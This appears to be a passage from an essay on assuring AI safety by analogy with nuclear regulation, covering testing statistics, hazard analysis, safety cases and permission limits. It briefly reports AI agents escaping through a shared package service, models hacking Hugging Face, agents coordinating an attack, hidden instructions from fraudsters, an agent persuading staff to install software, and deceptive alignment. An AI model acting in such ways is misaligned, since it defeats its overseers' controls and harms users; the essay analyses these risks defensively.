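Copies of one model make poor barriers against each other's failures. Ordinary software can be a good barrier when the check is simple, such as a spending limit, but many checks are not. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses self-driving cars in which a safety system checks the main system's decisions but relies on the same picture of the road. If that picture leaves out a pedestrian, the safety system cannot help. Giving the safety system its own picture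 is better, but building one usually takes more AI.

Stopping an AI agent is often safe, and easier than cooling a reactor after shutdown. Stopping is less safe if the agent is halfway through paying a company's staff, and it does not recover a stolen file or undo an email that someone has already read.

### Why the number of possible inputs is not the main obstacle

Pipe breaks vary without limit, but analysts manage with a few dozen calculations because similar breaks mostly behave alike. If a language model reads text as word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 fragments each. That number alone does not make the model's failures impossible to bound.

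Suppose the peak cladding temperature changes by at most 1,000 °F per square metre of break area (an invented figure). The largest break has an area of about 0.77 m². If 16 calculations are spaced 0.05 m² apart across that range, every possible break is within 0.025 m² of a calculated one, so its peak temperature can be at most 25 °F higher than in the nearest calculated case.

Even this smoothness is unnecessary if engineers know the rule a system is meant to follow. A pocket calculator can add 10²⁰ different pairs of numbers of up to ten digits, and a machine checking 1,000 pairs a second would need about three billion years to try them all. Engineers don't need to test every pair, because they know how addition works and can check that the circuit does it.

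Neither kind of help is available for a language model. Similar wording is a poor guide to similar behaviour, because adding the word "not" to a request may reverse the right answer, while rewording the whole request may leave it unchanged. If researchers found another measure of similarity under which similar prompts produced similar behaviour, the enormous number of possible prompts would be no more of an obstacle to bounding failures than the infinite number of possible pipe breaks.

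### What testing alone can establish

Without such a law, a developer can still test a random sample. If a system fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs enough trials that a system failing exactly that often would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

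(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999999 ≈ 3 million

As a rule of thumb, the number of trials is three divided by the claimed rate.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials needed | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

A single failure raises the middle figure to about 4.7 million. An AI company could still run that many short trials in parallel within a day, but getting valid evidence from them is harder. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, testers must draw the trials at random from the real pattern of use, judge every result correctly, and have reason to think that future use will resemble the past. A person who spent one minute judging each of three million answers would need 50,000 hours, or roughly 28 working years. An automated judge is faster,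 but if it misses half the failures, the same three million trials support a claim of no better than one failure in 500,000.

The result also does not cover deliberate attacks. At a failure rate of one in a million, a system that handles ten million requests a day could still fail about ten times a day.

Correcting the faults that tests reveal may help less than one would hope, as NRC staff argued about scram systems. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million demands. Another has 100,000, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands on each, testing will have revealed nearly all the faults in the first system but only about 1,000 in the second, and correcting those 1,000 lowers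 the second system's failure rate by 1 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby think serious failures of language models follow the pattern with many rare faults. They offer no measurements, but the misbehaviour that survived retraining and reappeared only in response to particular questions is consistent with this view.

An airliner's catastrophic failures must be rarer than about one in a billion flying hours, and demonstrating that by testing would take around 115,000 years. Certifiers can accept far less testing because engineers have examined the design in detail and have good reason to believe that it contains few faults or none. Without that knowledge, engineers can give a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing roughly an even chance of running for another 1,000. If they are already 95 per cent confident that it has no faults, the same record supports a forecast of about 10,000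 hours without failure. Nobody can yet examine a neural network well enough to justify such confidence, so the case for its safety has to rely much more on testing.

### Does a hazard analysis need a defined use?

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where a developer might state that a car can drive itself on motorways in clear weather. General models have no such domain, and she thinks the number of possible applications, each with its own risks, has made assessing these models "intractable". She proposes assessing each intended use separately.

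For each use, assessors consider the application, the people involved, the part of the system where problems could enter, legally protected characteristics such as race, and the assets at stake. One of Khlaaf's sample entries is for a program that detects skin cancer. Its training images poorly represent some groups of patients, so it is more likely to classify a cancer as harmless on non-white skin. She rates the hazard as probable and its severity as critical. If a publisher used the same program to sort pictures for a textbook, the fault would be the same but the hazard would be much smaller.

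This makes the list manageable, but Khlaaf leaves the probabilities to future research. Stating a domain also doesn't by itself keep people inside it. A car can disable self-driving when it leaves the motorway, but a chatbot sold for homework help has to classify each question as homework or not from the text alone.

The same difficulty arises with much simpler products. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of an electric motor whose maker does not know which car it will go into. The car might have a motor at each wheel, one on the rear axle plus one at each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Analysing all these layouts is more complicated than analysing one actual car. They too distinguish hazards, which depend on the application, from the dangerous capabilities that AI companies test for.

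In the 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby treat AI with a specific function separately from general-purpose AI. When a system has a specific function, analysts can anticipate its hazards from that function and where it operates, partly by asking what a careless or malicious person could do in the same job. A narrow function also lets developers remove some hazards. An AI medical adviser doesn't need to explain how to make chemical weapons, so its developer can block such requests.

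They think no one can assure a general-purpose model itself without knowing its application. Yet a tool that supports many applications has to meet more demands than any one of them, so it should arguably be held to a higher standard. They recommend that model developers give the builder of each application a way to connect outside checks.

Some of their other claims now look weaker. For example, they describe teamwork towards shared goals as unique to humans, which is hard to reconcile with several hundred agents organising an attack through a message board. But their argument about hazards depends only on not knowing how people will use the model.

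#### The case for a structured argument

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, are more hopeful. They think a developer can write a safety case for a model released for general use. They agree that assessing every risk scenario individually is "virtually impossible", but some arguments cover many scenarios at once. The simplest is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. A developer could also argue that safeguards would prevent such harm, that the model reliably avoids causing it, or that other AI systems have verified the model's safety.

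Their sample safety target is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Operating experience could not show that a system meets so low a target, so the case for its safety must rest almost entirely on argument. In 2024, it was reasonable to argue for many risks that AI models were unable to cause the harm. That argument no longer works for the hacking risk from models like those that broke into Hugging Face.

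Buhl and colleagues expected this argument to stop working as models became more capable, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable systems. They also accept that developers may have to restrict their safety cases to specific applications. Such a restriction would bring Buhl and colleagues close to Khlaaf's position.

Feakins and colleagues also want safety cases for advanced AI, but they think this line of work starts too late. It tends to justify a finished model by showing that tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aviation system is safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. They want developers to begin with hazards and record how they deal with each one, from the system's design to its retirement.

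Their sample argument supports the claim that a model will not lead to a catastrophe by showing that its developer has controlled two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. The developer cannot remove all the knowledge relevant to weapons from the training text, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse to help with them. It then trains the model to reason about safety rules, and somebody takes responsibility for accepting the remaining risk.

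Writing the argument down shows that controlling two hazards prevents a catastrophe only if no third hazard can cause one. Feakins and colleagues say it is currently unclear which hazardous events developers should identify. A safety case organises the evidence about a list of hazards, but developers need another way to compile the list.

Khlaaf, like Bloomfield and Rushby, is probably right that the bound has to come from a particular use, at least for ordinary harms such as a missed cancer. But Buhl and colleagues are right that some arguments do not depend on a particular use. The most convincing of these concern what a system cannot do, and a developer can limit what a system can do by restricting what it can access.

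### Bounding by permissions

A developer can assume that a model might do anything its permissions allow, rather than try to predict its behaviour. The developer would then list everything the system can affect, work out the worst result of any sequence of permitted actions, and remove permissions until that result is tolerable. The developer would also have to show that the limits hold even if the system tries to get round them. Adelard's example of an AI controller constrained by a mechanical valve stop works this way.

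#### A refund assistant

An online shop uses a language model to handle refunds. The model reads the customer's message and the order, then approves the refund, refuses it or passes it to staff. The customer receives one of three fixed messages. Ordinary payment software limits each refund to £50, sends it only to the card that paid for the order, and stops after £2,000 in a day. Staff check the refunds every morning.

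The worst financial loss is easy to work out. If the model starts approving everything just after the morning check, it can spend that day's £2,000 and another £2,000 after midnight before anyone looks, for a total loss of £4,000. A nuclear analyst would also assume that one barrier fails. If the daily limit stops working, only the account balance limits the loss, so the shop keeps no more than £5,000 in the account.

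These limits hold whether the cause is a misread message, hidden instructions from a fraudster, bad training or something nobody has thought of. But they don't cover every harm. The model might refuse mostly customers with foreign names, which would be unfair and probably illegal without breaching any limit. The shop could let every refused customer appeal to a person, but someone would first have to anticipate the discrimination. Even in this narrow job, bounding failures by permissions means listing harms instead of causes, and that list is shorter but can still be incomplete.

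#### An office agent

The shop's sales manager then gets a general assistant based on the same model. It can read and send email, search the web, edit shared files and run programs. The shared files include 200,000 customer records.

The agent could now email all the records to a stranger, send false invoices to every customer, or persuade a colleague in the IT department to install a program. Persuasion is the hardest of these to bound because it extends the agent's reach to whatever the colleague can do. A list of what the system can affect now has to include everything that the people it can write to, and the programs that read its output, have permission to do. OpenAI's agents got out in a similar way, through the shared package service.

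The shop can hide the customer records, restrict email to colleagues and run the agent's programs without a network connection. Each restriction closes some pathways but removes something the manager wanted. The manager could approve every message instead, but 200 messages a day at one minute each would take more than three hours. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that people supervising automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely.

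If the shop keeps the broad permissions, the worst result they allow is intolerable. The shop then has to argue that that result is unlikely, which requires failure rates that nobody has.

Permissions also do little when the text itself is harmful. A chatbot with no tools can only show its user text, but that text might explain how to make a poison. To block it, a filter would have to judge meaning and context. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that rewrites text, where a check may be unable to tell whether the user is a foreign speaker improving a letter or a student hiding plagiarism.

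#### Designing for an attacker

Unlike the mechanical stop on a valve, permission limits may also have to withstand a system that searches for weaknesses in them. Nuclear regulators deal with deliberate attackers through the design basis threat, a description of the attack that a plant's guards and barriers must be able to defeat. The NRC's version includes well-trained armed attackers, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, and the agency keeps the details secret. Plants test their defences with mock attacks. Multiplying the failure rates of two barriers makes little sense when someone is trying to defeat both, so the regulator specifies the attacker's resources instead of estimating how often attacks will happen. The design basis leaves out some attackers, because American plant owners do not have to defend against an enemy of the United States such as a foreign government.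 For AI, the attacker could be a user, an outsider or the model itself. A developer might require a sandbox to hold for a month against 10,000 cooperating copies of a model that know how the sandbox works, and would have reason to raise that number for each more capable model.

### The objection that nuclear lists are incomplete too

Two sociologists would say that comparisons like these are too favorable to nuclear power. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems where both parts interact in ways nobody planned and trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

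John Downer, in *Rational Accidents*, doubts that engineers can know a reactor is as safe as they calculate. Every test and model depends on assumptions, and some reasonable ones will turn out to be wrong. He thinks airliners became extremely safe through enormous flying experience, careful investigation of crashes and gradual changes in design. Reactor engineers have much less operating experience to learn from.

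Nuclear experts disagreed enormously about the chance of a failed shutdown, and the model of the large pipe break was missing an effect for decades. But reactor safety does not depend only on the list of design basis accidents. The limit on decay heat and the containment help no matter what starts an accident, as they did at Three Mile Island. Fukushima shows that these protections can fail too, so they reduce the need for a complete list but don't remove it. The list of failures for a widely connected AI agent is also incomplete, and the agent usually has much less protection that works regardless of the cause.

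The objection also gives AI developers little reassurance. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power, so he was not recommending it as a standard for other industries. An agent that uses many tools faster than people can follow fits his description of a dangerous system fairly well. Bloomfield and Rushby expect AI to cause the kind of accidents he described, partly because systems that use language can become involved in human affairs more deeply than their designers realise.

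Downer's account of aviation suggests that AI could become safer through operating experience, which accumulates much faster for AI than for reactors. But an aircraft design can stay in service for decades, and investigators can apply the lessons of one crash to every aircraft of that type. AI companies may replace a model within months, and nobody can be sure which lessons from the old model still apply to the new one.
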